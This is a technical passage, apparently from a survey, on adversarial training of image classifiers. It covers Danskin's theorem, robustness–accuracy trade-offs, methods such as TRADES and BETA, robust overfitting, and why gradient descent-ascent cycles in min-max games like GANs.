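After the attack, the classifier takes a gradient step on the loss at the altered image and treats the perturbation as a constant. But the worst perturbation depends on the weights, so this shortcut needs a justification, which Danskin's theorem supplies. Let $\phi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,u+\delta,c)$ be the worst loss on one example. If $S$ is compact, the gradient of $L$ in $\theta$ is continuous, and a single perturbation $\delta^*$ attains the maximum, then

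$$\nabla\phi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,u+\delta^*,c).$$

A small change in the weights also shifts the best perturbation $\delta^*$, but this shift has no first-order effect on the loss because $\delta^*$ already maximises it.

### When the outer gradient points the wrong way

The theorem gives a weaker result when several perturbations tie for the maximum. The rate at which the worst loss changes along a direction $h$ is then the largest value of $h^\top\nabla_\theta L$ among the tied perturbations. Mądry and colleagues proved that the worst loss rises along the gradient at any one of these perturbations, but this does not imply their conclusion that a step against that gradient lowers the worst loss.

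*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample. The problem arises, for example, when two perturbations tie for the highest loss and have gradients $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$. A step against $(1,2)$ lowers the first perturbation's loss at a rate of 5 but raises the second's at a rate of 3, so the worst loss rises however small the step. A step against the average, $(1,0)$, lowers both at a rate of 1. This vector is the shortest weighted average of the gradients, so multiple gradient descent would choose it if each perturbation were an objective.

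Latorre and colleagues based an algorithm on the corrected reading of the theorem. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes it as collecting a finite set of attacks on each example and looking for the best weighted combination of their gradients. On CIFAR10 it gained robustness faster than PGD training early on and was more stable. PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, both standard components, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why.

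*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that when an attack misses the maximum, the gradient at the point it finds can be zero, which would stop training even though the worst loss could still fall. In both of Mądry and colleagues' experiments, however, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily. *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* finds that gradients in the outer step are larger and more variable than in ordinary training, which slows the usual optimiser. It proposes limiting how much each example contributes to a batch.

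### Why this is closer to minimisation than GAN training

The worst loss $\phi(\theta)$ depends only on the classifier's weights. If every attack reached the maximum, adversarial training would minimise the average of $\phi$ over the data. A GAN's discriminator, by contrast, keeps its weights between steps and can lag behind the generator, so the two networks can cycle without converging.

For a linear classifier, the opponent disappears from the problem altogether. Let the classifier predict the sign of $w^\top u$, with labels $c=\pm1$. The worst perturbation moves each feature by $\varepsilon$ against its weight, so

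$$\max_{\delta\in S}\ \max\big(0,\,1-c\,w^\top(u+\delta)\big)=\max\Big(0,\ 1-c\,w^\top u+\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|\Big).$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary loss with a penalty on large weights. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves that minimising this loss produces a robust classifier when the features are independent and have symmetric class means. This classifier gives no weight to features whose class means are closer to zero than $\varepsilon$.

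Whether adversarial training converges can depend on how often the attack is renewed. Balcan and colleagues studied a version in which the classifier trains to completion on each fixed set of perturbations before the next attack. Suppose a feature averages 0.1 in the positive class and −0.1 in the negative class, and $\varepsilon=0.3$. If its weight is positive, the attack shifts the positive-class average to −0.2, and the classifier learns a negative weight. The next attack shifts the average to 0.4, and the weight becomes positive again. With enough such features and strong enough regularisation, this procedure never converges, although the game has an equilibrium with a robust classifier. If the attack is instead renewed after every small gradient step, the weight moves towards zero and settles near it.

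### Clean loss and attacked loss

Robustness has a price on clean data. Mądry and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR10 with networks of two sizes:

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Wide, adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Narrow, ordinary | 92.7% | 0.8% |
| Narrow, adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |

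Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points in the wide network and 13.3 points in the narrow one. The smallest networks became accurate with ordinary training, but when trained against PGD they gave every image the same label. Part of the conflict therefore comes from limited capacity, since a boundary that leaves a margin around every image has a more complicated shape than one that only separates the classes.

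*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) makes the relation between the two objectives exact:

$$\text{robust error}=\text{natural error}+\text{boundary error}$$

A classifier's robust error is the sum of its natural error and its boundary error. Natural error is the share of clean inputs that it gets wrong, and boundary error is the share that it gets right but that a permitted perturbation can push across the decision boundary. If PGD finds every successful attack, the wide network's robust error is 4.8% natural plus 91.7% boundary error after ordinary training, and 12.7% plus 41.5% after adversarial training. Giving up clean accuracy reduces robust error only if boundary error falls by more than natural error rises.

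The paper's training method, TRADES, has one term for each kind of error:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta,u,c)+\beta\max_{\delta\in S}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(u)\,\|\,p_\theta(u+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here $p_\theta(u)$ is the classifier's list of class probabilities, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much a perturbation changes it. The second term does not depend on the correct label and penalises only this change. In multi-objective terms, TRADES is linear scalarisation with a weight $\beta$ that the user fixes in advance. A larger $\beta$ makes the classifier more stable but less accurate on clean inputs. TRADES won the final round of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge.

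### Do accuracy and robustness have to conflict?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that for some data no classifier can be both robust and accurate. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) gives a version of their example. One strong feature equals the label, +1 or −1, with probability 0.9 and is wrong otherwise. There are also $d$ weak features, each normally distributed with mean $10c/\sqrt d$ and standard deviation 1.

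With 10,000 weak features, each has a mean of 0.1 in the positive class, but their average is ten standard deviations from zero, so a classifier that uses the average is almost never wrong. An attack that shifts every feature by 0.2 moves the average equally far to the other side of zero, which makes the same classifier almost always wrong. The strong feature is too large for this attack to change its sign, so a classifier that uses it alone is right 90% of the time with or without the attack.

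No classifier can avoid this conflict, because an attacked input whose strong feature is right looks identical to a clean input of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. Inputs with a wrong strong feature make up 10% of the data, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy must get at least 90% of them right. It then gets at least 90% of their attacked look-alikes wrong, which limits its accuracy under attack to 9%. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) similarly argues that high accuracy in one environment often relies on correlations that don't hold in another. There too, the remedy of using only stable features can reduce accuracy on the original data.

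Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real image datasets do not have this structure. In the datasets they examined, the changes an attack can make are too small to close the gap between images of different classes, so a classifier that gives each input the class of its nearest image would give an image the same label before and after an attack. They prove that a locally Lipschitz function, one whose output changes only at a limited rate as the input changes, can be both accurate and robust on such data. In their experiments, existing training methods either failed to produce such functions or generalised poorly from training to test images. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, improved generalisation.

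Training may fail to find a robust classifier even when one exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of data distributions, each of which has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. For any of these distributions, a simple algorithm finds a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy, because one coordinate always reveals the label. The robust features also determine the label, but the rule differs between distributions, and a finite sample does not contain enough information to learn it. Every learning algorithm therefore has less than 51% robust accuracy when averaged over the family.

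More data can ease this kind of conflict. In robust self-training, an ordinary model labels extra inputs, and a second model trains on them to resist attacks. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proves that this removes the trade-off in linear regression without noise. Although the theorem covers a much simpler problem than image classification, it and the effect of network size suggest that the trade-off on image benchmarks has more to do with how models learn than with the images themselves.

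Some attacks may also not be worth training on. Yi, Lai and Li (2026), in *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training*, attribute the loss of clean accuracy to perturbations that lead away from the set of realistic images. They approximate that set with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and measure how much of each perturbation runs along it. In each batch, they keep the perturbations for the half of the images where this component is largest and leave the other half clean. They report higher clean accuracy with no loss of robustness, though training takes 1.24 times as long. Training on more clean images should raise clean accuracy anyway, so the unchanged robustness is the more informative result.

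### Steering between the two gradients

Even when a classifier could do well on both objectives, their gradients can disagree during training. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, argue that a fixed weighted average of clean and attacked loss handles this badly. Let $g_{\text{clean}}$ and $g_{\text{adv}}$ be the gradients of the two losses and $\omega$ the angle between them. Their measure of conflict is

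$$\|g_{\text{clean}}\|\,\|g_{\text{adv}}\|\,(1-\cos\omega).$$

They prove that this measure is at most proportional to $\varepsilon^2$ if the limit applies to the perturbation's total length. This is because the measure never exceeds half the squared distance between the gradients, and that distance grows at most in proportion to the perturbation if the gradient changes smoothly with the input. If the limit applies to each pixel instead, their bound also grows with the square of the number of pixels.

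Xue and colleagues also measured the conflict, because an upper bound does not show that it must grow. They trained a logistic regression to tell the digit 1 from the digit 2, where the worst attack has an exact formula, and varied the attack limit from 0.05 to 0.3. As the limit rose, conflict grew almost quadratically and accuracy fell on both clean and attacked images. Their measure is broader than the usual meaning of conflict, though, because it is positive whenever the gradients differ in direction, even if the angle between them is small and a step along either would lower both losses.

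Their update rule sets a target cosine $\gamma$. If $\cos\omega$ is above it, the classifier follows the clean gradient alone. Otherwise it follows

$$g_{\text{adv}}+\frac{\|g_{\text{adv}}\|}{\|g_{\text{clean}}\|}\left(\frac{\gamma\sin\omega}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}-\cos\omega\right)g_{\text{clean}},$$

which makes an angle of exactly $\arccos\gamma$ with the clean gradient.

For $g_{\text{clean}}=(1,0)$, $g_{\text{adv}}=(-0.6,0.8)$ and $\gamma=0.8$, the rule gives about $(1.07,0.8)$. To first order, a step against this vector lowers the clean loss and leaves the attacked loss unchanged, whereas a step against the plain average, $(0.2,0.4)$, would lower both. With more sharply opposed gradients, the rule would raise the attacked loss, so it prioritises clean accuracy over joint improvement. Xue and colleagues motivate the rule with exactly opposite gradients of equal length, whose average is zero,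 but their formula also gives zero in that case.

The reported results are nevertheless striking. On CIFAR10 with a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, and a limit of 8, the new rule and an equally weighted average gave these accuracies:

| Test | Equal weights | Conflict-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 82.4% | 86.6% |
| PGD | 47.0% | 74.4% |
| Auto-PGD | 40.0% | 63.0% |
| Targeted FAB | 65.4% | 68.6% |

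Auto-PGD adjusts its own step size, and FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The gains were smaller on CIFAR100, which has 100 classes.

These robustness figures are probably too high. When the limit rose fourfold to 32, accuracy under PGD fell only from 74.4% to 70.3%, whereas accuracy under Auto-PGD fell to 44.6%. The small drop under PGD suggests that it was missing attacks that existed. The CIFAR10 table also leaves out AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that the public leaderboard RobustBench uses to rank classifiers. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) tested nine models they describe as top performers on RobustBench. The best of the nine, a much larger network than a ResNet-18, had 70.69% accuracy on CIFAR10 under AutoAttack with a limit of 8.

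### Bounding the worst loss from both sides

Fan and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness*, combine gradients to try to lower a different pair of objectives, a lower and an upper bound on the worst loss. The lower bound is the loss under an actual attack. The upper bound comes from interval bound propagation, which passes a range of values for every pixel through the network, layer by layer, to obtain a range that contains every possible output.

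When the two gradients have a positive inner product, the method steps in the direction that bisects the angle between them. When the inner product is negative, it gives one gradient priority and removes the part of it that would raise the other loss. With the two gradients from the earlier example and priority for $(-0.6,0.8)$, the result is $(0,0.8)$. This lowers the preferred loss and leaves the other unchanged to first order, which the conflict-aware rule does not guarantee. The attacked loss has priority while the attacks meet a required strength. The requirement tightens during training, so later steps mostly favour the certified loss.

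Fan and Li could not verify the robustness of their largest CIFAR10 network on 66.57% of test images at a limit of 8, compared with 66.94% for the best competing method with the same type of bound. Choosing the weights adaptively cut verified error by 9.1% to 31.9% compared with equal fixed weights. But training for a guarantee reduces accuracy on clean images, and the network misclassified 52.86% of them. At a limit of 2, the method did worse than its main competitor, with 51.66% verified error against 46.03%, although the competitor's figure came from a more precise verification method.

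### Why attacker and defender may need different losses

So far, the attacker and the defender have used the same loss. Robey and colleagues argue that this is a mistake, because the aim is to reduce the number of wrong answers. That number jumps when a predicted label changes and gives no useful gradient, so training replaces it with a smooth surrogate such as cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error. Lowering this bound helps the defender because the error can never exceed it, but the attacker may raise the bound without increasing the error.

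In an example based on theirs, a classifier chooses among ten classes, and the attacker has two possible perturbations. Under the first, the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09 and the remaining eight 0.10 each. Under the second, it gives the correct class 0.49 and one other class 0.51. Only the second causes an error, but the first has the higher cross-entropy, 2.21 against 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy will therefore choose the first, even though it doesn't cause an error.

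Their alternative lets the attacker maximise the margin

$$M_j(u+\delta)=s_j(u+\delta)-s_c(u+\delta),$$

where $s_j$ is the classifier's score for a wrong class $j$ and $s_c$ its score for the correct one. A positive margin means a wrong answer. The attack, called BETA (best targeted attack), searches separately for the best perturbation towards each wrong class and keeps the one with the largest margin. The defender then lowers the cross-entropy on that perturbed input. If the searches are exact, BETA finds an error whenever one exists.

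The game becomes non-zero-sum because the players now optimise different functions, although their goals for the number of errors remain directly opposed. Danskin's theorem therefore no longer justifies treating the outer step as descent on the worst-case cross-entropy, because the attacker does not maximise cross-entropy. The defender instead lowers an upper bound on the error at the perturbation the attacker chooses.

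As an attack, BETA came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack on all nine leading CIFAR10 models in the comparison. It used 30 steps and no restarts, while AutoAttack used 100 steps and five restarts. Each BETA attack still needs nine searches on a ten-class dataset, so training with it takes a lot of compute.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found on four image datasets that during adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images can fall substantially while the network continues to improve on attacked training images. Large networks trained without attacks usually keep improving on test data, or at least do not get much worse, when they train for longer than necessary. Stopping adversarial training early matched the gains of virtually all the newer training algorithms of the time, and no other remedy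 they tried did significantly better when used on its own.

Robey and colleagues attribute this overfitting to the mismatched surrogate. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR10 and compared the best checkpoint, chosen on held-out data, with the last one:

| Training method | Clean, best | 40-step PGD, best | 40-step PGD, last | Auto-PGD, best | Auto-PGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 45.91% | 39.45% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
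| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64% | 47.76% | 42.92% | 43.34% | 41.33% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.02% | 43.94% | 42.56% | 41.44% | 41.02% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 45.22% | 45.00% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 49.20% | 48.70% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

With ten-step BETA training, robust accuracy hardly fell between the best and last checkpoints. With PGD training, it fell by 6.5 points under 40-step PGD but by only 1.7 under Auto-PGD, so the measured amount of robust overfitting depends on the attack. At their best checkpoints, the models trained with ten-step BETA and PGD were almost equally robust to Auto-PGD, and the BETA model had 1.7 points more clean accuracy. Stopping PGD training early therefore gives most of BETA's robustness benefit. The results fit the explanation that the surrogate loss causes robust overfitting, but they come from one dataset and one network architecture.

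The BETA rows also show that the clean and attacked objectives still compete, even with the changed losses. As the number of attack steps in training rises from 5 to 20, clean accuracy falls by 4.9 points and accuracy under Auto-PGD rises by 3.8. The strength of the training attack acts much like the weight $\beta$ in TRADES.

### Several attacks at once

A classifier may face several kinds of perturbation, such as small changes to every pixel and large changes to a few. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that adversarial training works well in practice at least against the kind of perturbation used in training, and extends it to several kinds together. If $S_1,\dots,S_m$ are the sets of permitted perturbations, then

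$$\max_{\delta\in S_1\cup\dots\cup S_m}L(\theta,u+\delta,c)=\max_i\ \max_{\delta\in S_i}L(\theta,u+\delta,c).$$

When a classifier is trained against several kinds of attack, the loss against each kind is a separate objective. Training on the union of the attacks minimises the largest of these losses for each example, which is worst-case scalarisation. Averaging the losses would be linear scalarisation, which allows good results against one kind of attack to make up for poor results against another.

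The attacker can also have several objectives. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization*, Bui, Le and colleagues (2023) consider a perturbation that has to fool several models, work on many images, or survive changes such as rotation. Plain multiple gradient descent did poorly because one objective tended to dominate and the search kept improving objectives it had already achieved. For example, if an image already fools one of three models, increasing that model's error doesn't help fool the other two.

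Their remedy adds a penalty to the calculation of the weights. If the first $s$ of $m$ goals have been achieved and the weights $w_i$ sum to 1, the penalty is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{s}w_i^2+\frac{1}{m-s}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{s}w_i\Big)^2.$$

The added term is zero only when all the weight is on unachieved goals. The original term still favours directions that improve every goal, which helps the search keep the goals it has already achieved. In tests on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, the method outperformed earlier methods on all three kinds of attack, and training a group of models on its attacks made the group more robust.

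## Why does gradient training of two opponents go round in circles?

When both players keep their parameters from one step to the next, as in GAN training, gradient descent-ascent (GDA) can circle a solution forever, spiral away from it, or settle at a point that is not a solution. Circling and spiralling can happen even when each player controls only one number.

### The game xy

The first player chooses a number $x$ to minimise the loss $f(x,y)=xy$, and the opponent chooses $y$ to maximise it. The only Nash equilibrium is $x=y=0$, where neither player can change the loss alone. If either number is not zero, the other player can move the loss arbitrarily far in its own favour. Matching pennies is the same game in shifted and rescaled coordinates, except that its probabilities must lie between 0 and 1.

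With steps so small that the motion is continuous, GDA becomes

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-y,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=x,$$

and the squared distance from the equilibrium changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}(x^2+y^2)=2x(-y)+2y(x)=0.$$

The distance from the origin never changes, so the path is a circle. Starting from $(1,0)$, the path is $x=\cos t$, $y=\sin t$, which returns to its start at time $2\pi$.

At $(1,0)$, $x$ is positive, so the opponent raises $y$. Once $y$ is positive, the first player lowers $x$. At $(0,1)$, $x$ has reached its equilibrium value, but $y$ is still positive, so $x$ keeps falling and becomes negative. The opponent then lowers $y$ until it also passes zero. Each player reacts correctly to the other's current position but doesn't account for the other's next move.

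*Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) points out that these are the equations of classical mechanics. They describe a weight on a frictionless spring, with $y$ as its position and $x$ as its momentum. The quantity $\tfrac12(x^2+y^2)$ is the weight's energy, which is conserved because there is no friction.

### Simultaneous steps spiral outwards

Real training takes steps of a finite size $\eta$. When both players update at once, the new pair is $(x-\eta y,\ y+\eta x)$. The terms $-2\eta xy$ and $+2\eta xy$ cancel in its squared distance, which leaves

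$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)\,(x_t^2+y_t^2).$$

From $(1,0)$ with $\eta=0.1$, the squared distance from the origin grows by 1% per step. After 100 steps, or about 1.6 turns, the radius is $1.01^{50}\approx1.64$. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) explain this geometrically in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*. The gradients point along the tangent to the circle, so each step ends outside it.

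Smaller steps slow the growth. With $\eta=0.01$, going equally far around the centre takes 1,000 steps and ends at a radius of about 1.05. But the factor $1+\eta^2$ exceeds 1 for every step size, so any fixed $\eta$ leads to divergence. If the steps shrink fast enough during training, the total growth stays finite, but the radius still never falls.

The game itself therefore causes the circling, and approximation error makes the path spiral outward. Xue and Bailey (2026), in *Implicit Midpoint Gradient Descent*, identify simultaneous GDA with Euler's method for following a differential equation. Euler's method is known to add energy to systems of this kind. Their update rule instead evaluates the gradients halfway between the old and new points. This keeps the distance from the equilibrium exactly constant for any step size, so the path still circles the equilibrium without approaching it.

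### Alternating steps stay bounded

If the players alternate and the first player moves first, the updates are

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta x_{t+1}.$$

These steps conserve a slightly different quantity, $x^2+y^2-\eta xy$. To see this, write $x',y'$ for the new values. Since $y'-\eta x'=y$ and $x'+\eta y=x$,

$$x'^2+y'(y'-\eta x')=x'^2+y'y=x'(x'+\eta y)+y^2=x'x+y^2=x^2+y^2-\eta xy.$$

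The path stays on an ellipse tilted at 45 degrees. Starting from $(1,0)$ with $\eta=0.1$, its distance from the equilibrium stays between 0.976 and 1.026, so it neither diverges nor converges. Bailey and colleagues prove the general result for the case where the maximiser moves first, which changes the sign of the last term.

The step size must be below 2, because at $\eta=2$ the conserved quantity becomes $(x-y)^2$, which no longer confines the path. From $(1,0)$, for example, the updates give $(1,2)$, $(-3,-4)$, $(5,6)$ and so on, growing without limit. Bailey and colleagues include $\eta=2$ in their theorem, but their bound doesn't limit the path at that value.

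When each player has many parameters, as neural networks do, the corresponding game is $f(x,y)=x^\top My$, where $x$ and $y$ are vectors and $M$ is a matrix. The singular value decomposition of $M$ gives a change of coordinates that splits this game into separate copies of $xy$ with strengths $\sigma_i$. In each copy, the players circle the origin at speed $\sigma_i$, and each simultaneous step multiplies their squared distance from it by $1+\eta^2\sigma_i^2$. With $\eta=0.1$, the squared distance grows by 1% per step in a copy of strength 1 and doubles in a copy of strength 10. Alternating steps stay bounded if $\eta$ is below 2 divided by the largest strength.

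### Curvature pulls and interaction turns

When a single loss is minimised, the derivatives of its gradient form a symmetric matrix, because the order of differentiation does not matter. A symmetric matrix stretches or shrinks space along perpendicular directions and has no rotation in it. Games lose this symmetry. The first player descends $f$ and the opponent descends $-f$, so their combined gradient is $v=(\nabla_xf,\,-\nabla_yf)$. With subscripts for second derivatives, its derivative matrix is

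$$J=\begin{pmatrix}f_{xx}&f_{xy}\\-f_{yx}&-f_{yy}\end{pmatrix}
=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}f_{xx}&0\\0&-f_{yy}\end{pmatrix}}_{S}
+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&f_{xy}\\-f_{yx}&0\end{pmatrix}}_{A}.$$

Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, build their analysis on the fact that any game's derivative matrix splits in exactly one way into a symmetric part $S$ and an antisymmetric part $A$. In a two-player zero-sum game, $S$ contains each player's own curvature and $A$ contains the interaction between them. Near an equilibrium, a small displacement $z$ changes at the rate $-Jz$, so

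$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\tfrac12\|z\|^2=-z^\top Sz-z^\top Az=-z^\top Sz.$$

The antisymmetric term is always zero, so the interaction can turn the path but can't change its distance from the equilibrium. Only the curvature can change that distance. The game $xy$ has no curvature, so its path is a circle.

If $A$ is zero everywhere, the game is a potential game, and the players in effect descend one shared function. If $S$ is zero everywhere, the game is Hamiltonian, and $\tfrac12\|v\|^2$ stays constant. Neither class is the same as the class of zero-sum games. When the players' losses are $x^2+y^2$ and $-(x^2+y^2)$, the game is zero-sum, but $x$ moves to 0 while $y$ moves away from 0, without any rotation. The losses $x(y-b)$ and $-(x-a)y$ do not sum to zero, yet the players circle the point $(a,b)$. Players circle only when their interaction pushes them in opposite senses, which is common in zero-sum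 games but also happens in other games.

### From a circle to an inward spiral

Adding curvature to the game $xy$ gives

$$f(x,y)=\frac c2x^2+xy-\frac c2y^2.$$

A positive $c$ penalises each player for moving away from zero. The continuous motion is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\begin{pmatrix}x\\y\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-c&-1\\1&-c\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x\\y\end{pmatrix},$$

and the eigenvalues of this matrix are $-c\pm i$. The real part, $-c$, is the rate at which the distance shrinks, and the imaginary part is the speed of rotation. From a distance of 1, the radius at time $t$ is $e^{-ct}$, so with $c=0.1$ one full turn brings the players about 47% closer to the equilibrium.

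Simultaneous steps multiply the squared distance by $(1-\eta c)^2+\eta^2$. With $\eta=0.1$ and a start at distance 1, the results are:

| $c$ | Continuous motion | Factor per step | Radius after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | outward spiral | 1.0301 | 4.41 |
| 0 | circle | 1.01 | 1.64 |
| 0.05 | inward spiral | 1.000025 | 1.001 |
| 0.1 | inward spiral | 0.9901 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | inward spiral | 0.9125 | 0.01 |

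At $c=0.05$, the continuous path converges but GDA diverges very slowly, because the curvature doesn't quite offset the error from the finite step. GDA converges only if $\eta<2c/(1+c^2)$.

A stronger interaction makes this harder. If the middle term is $bxy$, the limit becomes $\eta<2c/(b^2+c^2)$. For $b=10$ and $c=0.1$, the step size must be below 0.002. Even at the best step size, about 0.001, halving the distance takes nearly 14,000 steps. Rotation can therefore make training impractically slow even when it converges.

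*Limiting Behaviors of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization via Continuous-Time Systems* (Grimmer, Lu and colleagues, 2022) extends this to smooth min-max problems in general. For small steps, its condition is roughly that each player's own curvature must exceed half the step size times the square of the interaction.

They also report that added curvature makes a very small GAN converge. Its data and noise are both $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the generator adds a number $g$ to the noise, and the discriminator is a logistic function with one weight $d$. With $\eta=0.2$, they find that simultaneous GDA converges only if the penalty $\frac\alpha2g^2-\frac\alpha2d^2$ has $\alpha$ above about 0.269. But the objective they write down needs no penalty. At $g=d=0$, its second derivatives are 0 in $g$ and −1/2 in $d$, and its mixed derivative is 1/2. The eigenvalues of the motion are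 then about $-0.25\pm0.43i$, so GDA with their step size converges when started near the equilibrium. Reversing the sign of the objective gives eigenvalues of about $0.25\pm0.43i$ and the reported threshold, so the experiment probably used the wrong sign. It still illustrates how a penalty can overcome outward curvature, but it is not evidence that this GAN needs one.

Curvature can also push outwards near an equilibrium and inwards further away. In another of their examples, $f(x,y)=p(x)+\alpha xy-p(y)$ with $p(x)=x^4-10x^2+9$. Under continuous GDA,

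$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\tfrac12(x^2+y^2)=20(x^2+y^2)-4(x^4+y^4).$$

This is positive at any distance below $\sqrt5$, except at the origin, and negative at any distance above $\sqrt{10}$, so paths from both sides end up in the ring between these distances. For $\alpha>10$ the ring contains no point where both gradients are zero, and the motion settles into a closed loop, called a limit cycle. A limit cycle is more robust than the circles of the game $xy$, because paths return to it after a small disturbance. In the game $xy$, the circle depends on where the players start, so a small disturbance moves them permanently to another one.

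### Why the loss curve does not show progress

Under continuous gradient descent, a single loss $L$ changes at the rate $-\|\nabla L\|^2$, so it falls until the gradient vanishes. In a min-max problem,

$$\frac{df}{dt}=-\|\nabla_xf\|^2+\|\nabla_yf\|^2,$$

which can have either sign. On the circle from $(1,0)$, the loss is $xy=\tfrac12\sin2t$. It swings between −1/2 and 1/2 and equals its equilibrium value, 0, four times per turn, each time at a distance of 1 from the equilibrium. A low loss for the first player may only mean that the opponent is in a weak position at that moment.

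No other measure can fall steadily along a closed path either, because the path returns to its starting point, where the measure has its original value. On an inward spiral, the distance from the equilibrium falls, but measuring it requires knowing where the equilibrium is. The length of the combined gradient $v$ is easier to compute, and in the example with constant curvature it is proportional to the distance. In more general games, this length can rise on the way to a solution, and it is also zero at some points that are not solutions.

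Letcher and colleagues list the lack of a progress measure as a separate problem from cycling and slow convergence. They note that the losses of a GAN's generator and discriminator are not useful for judging image quality, and that automatic quality scores cannot replace looking at samples.

### Recurrence

With more than two parameters, a path can circle without ever exactly repeating itself. Two independent copies of $xy$ with strengths 1 and $\sqrt2$ never return to their starting points at the same moment, but given enough time they both come arbitrarily close at once. This behaviour is an example of Poincaré recurrence, in which almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its start infinitely often.

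Poincaré proved that motion is recurrent if it preserves volume and every path stays within bounds. A small cloud of starting points then keeps its volume as it moves through a limited region. It cannot keep entering new space, so parts of it must eventually pass through places where the cloud has been before. Alternating GDA on $x^\top My$ has both properties for small enough steps, and Bailey and colleagues use them to prove that it is recurrent. Simultaneous GDA has neither, since on $xy$ each step enlarges areas by a factor of $1+\eta^2$.

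*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves recurrence for a large family of learning rules in games with finitely many options. Each player keeps a running total of what each option would have earned and plays the mixed strategy that maximises the expected total minus a penalty, which usually favours spreading probability across the options. Different penalties give different rules, including a form of gradient ascent and the multiplicative updates used for group weights in distributionally robust optimisation. The theorem applies in continuous time to two-player zero-sum games that have an equilibrium in which both players use every option, such as matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors. It holds even if the players use different penalties.

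If no equilibrium uses every option, the probability of playing the options that appear in no equilibrium falls to zero, and play then keeps moving among the remaining ones. Play is certain to converge if the game's only equilibrium is a pair of pure strategies. *No-regret learning in harmonic games* (2024) extends the recurrence result to harmonic games, which can have any number of players and behave in the opposite way to potential games.

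These learners nevertheless achieve low regret, the usual measure of performance. Regret is the average payoff a player gives up by not having used the best fixed strategy throughout. In the setting of Mertikopoulos and colleagues, it shrinks at least in proportion to $1/t$ whatever the opponent does. In a zero-sum game, the players' average strategies therefore approach equilibrium, but low regret guarantees little about the strategies in use at the end of training.

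Random noise breaks the recurrence, which matters in practice because networks are usually trained with gradients estimated from random batches of data. *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) adds random shocks of size $\sigma$ to the continuous motion. In the game $xy$, the mean squared distance from the equilibrium then grows by $2\sigma^2$ per unit of time, and the average time to get closer to the equilibrium than the starting point, by any given amount, is infinite. In the game $\tfrac12x^2-\tfrac12y^2$, which has curvature but no interaction, the mean squared distance settles at $\sigma^2$. Curvature therefore limits the effect of noise as well as of finite steps.

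Noise affects mixed strategies differently because probabilities are bounded. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos, 2025) shows that noise repeatedly brings every player arbitrarily close to a pure strategy. In zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every option, play drifts on average away from the mixed strategies in the middle. In matching pennies, the players would repeatedly come close to all heads or all tails, although the equilibrium is an even mixture. They could not settle on either, because the noisy process can converge only to pure equilibria and matching pennies has none.

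### Settling at the wrong point

*Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2019) uses hidden bilinear games to model the indirect competition between a GAN's networks. In these games, a smooth function turns each player's parameters into a strategy for a simple game such as matching pennies.

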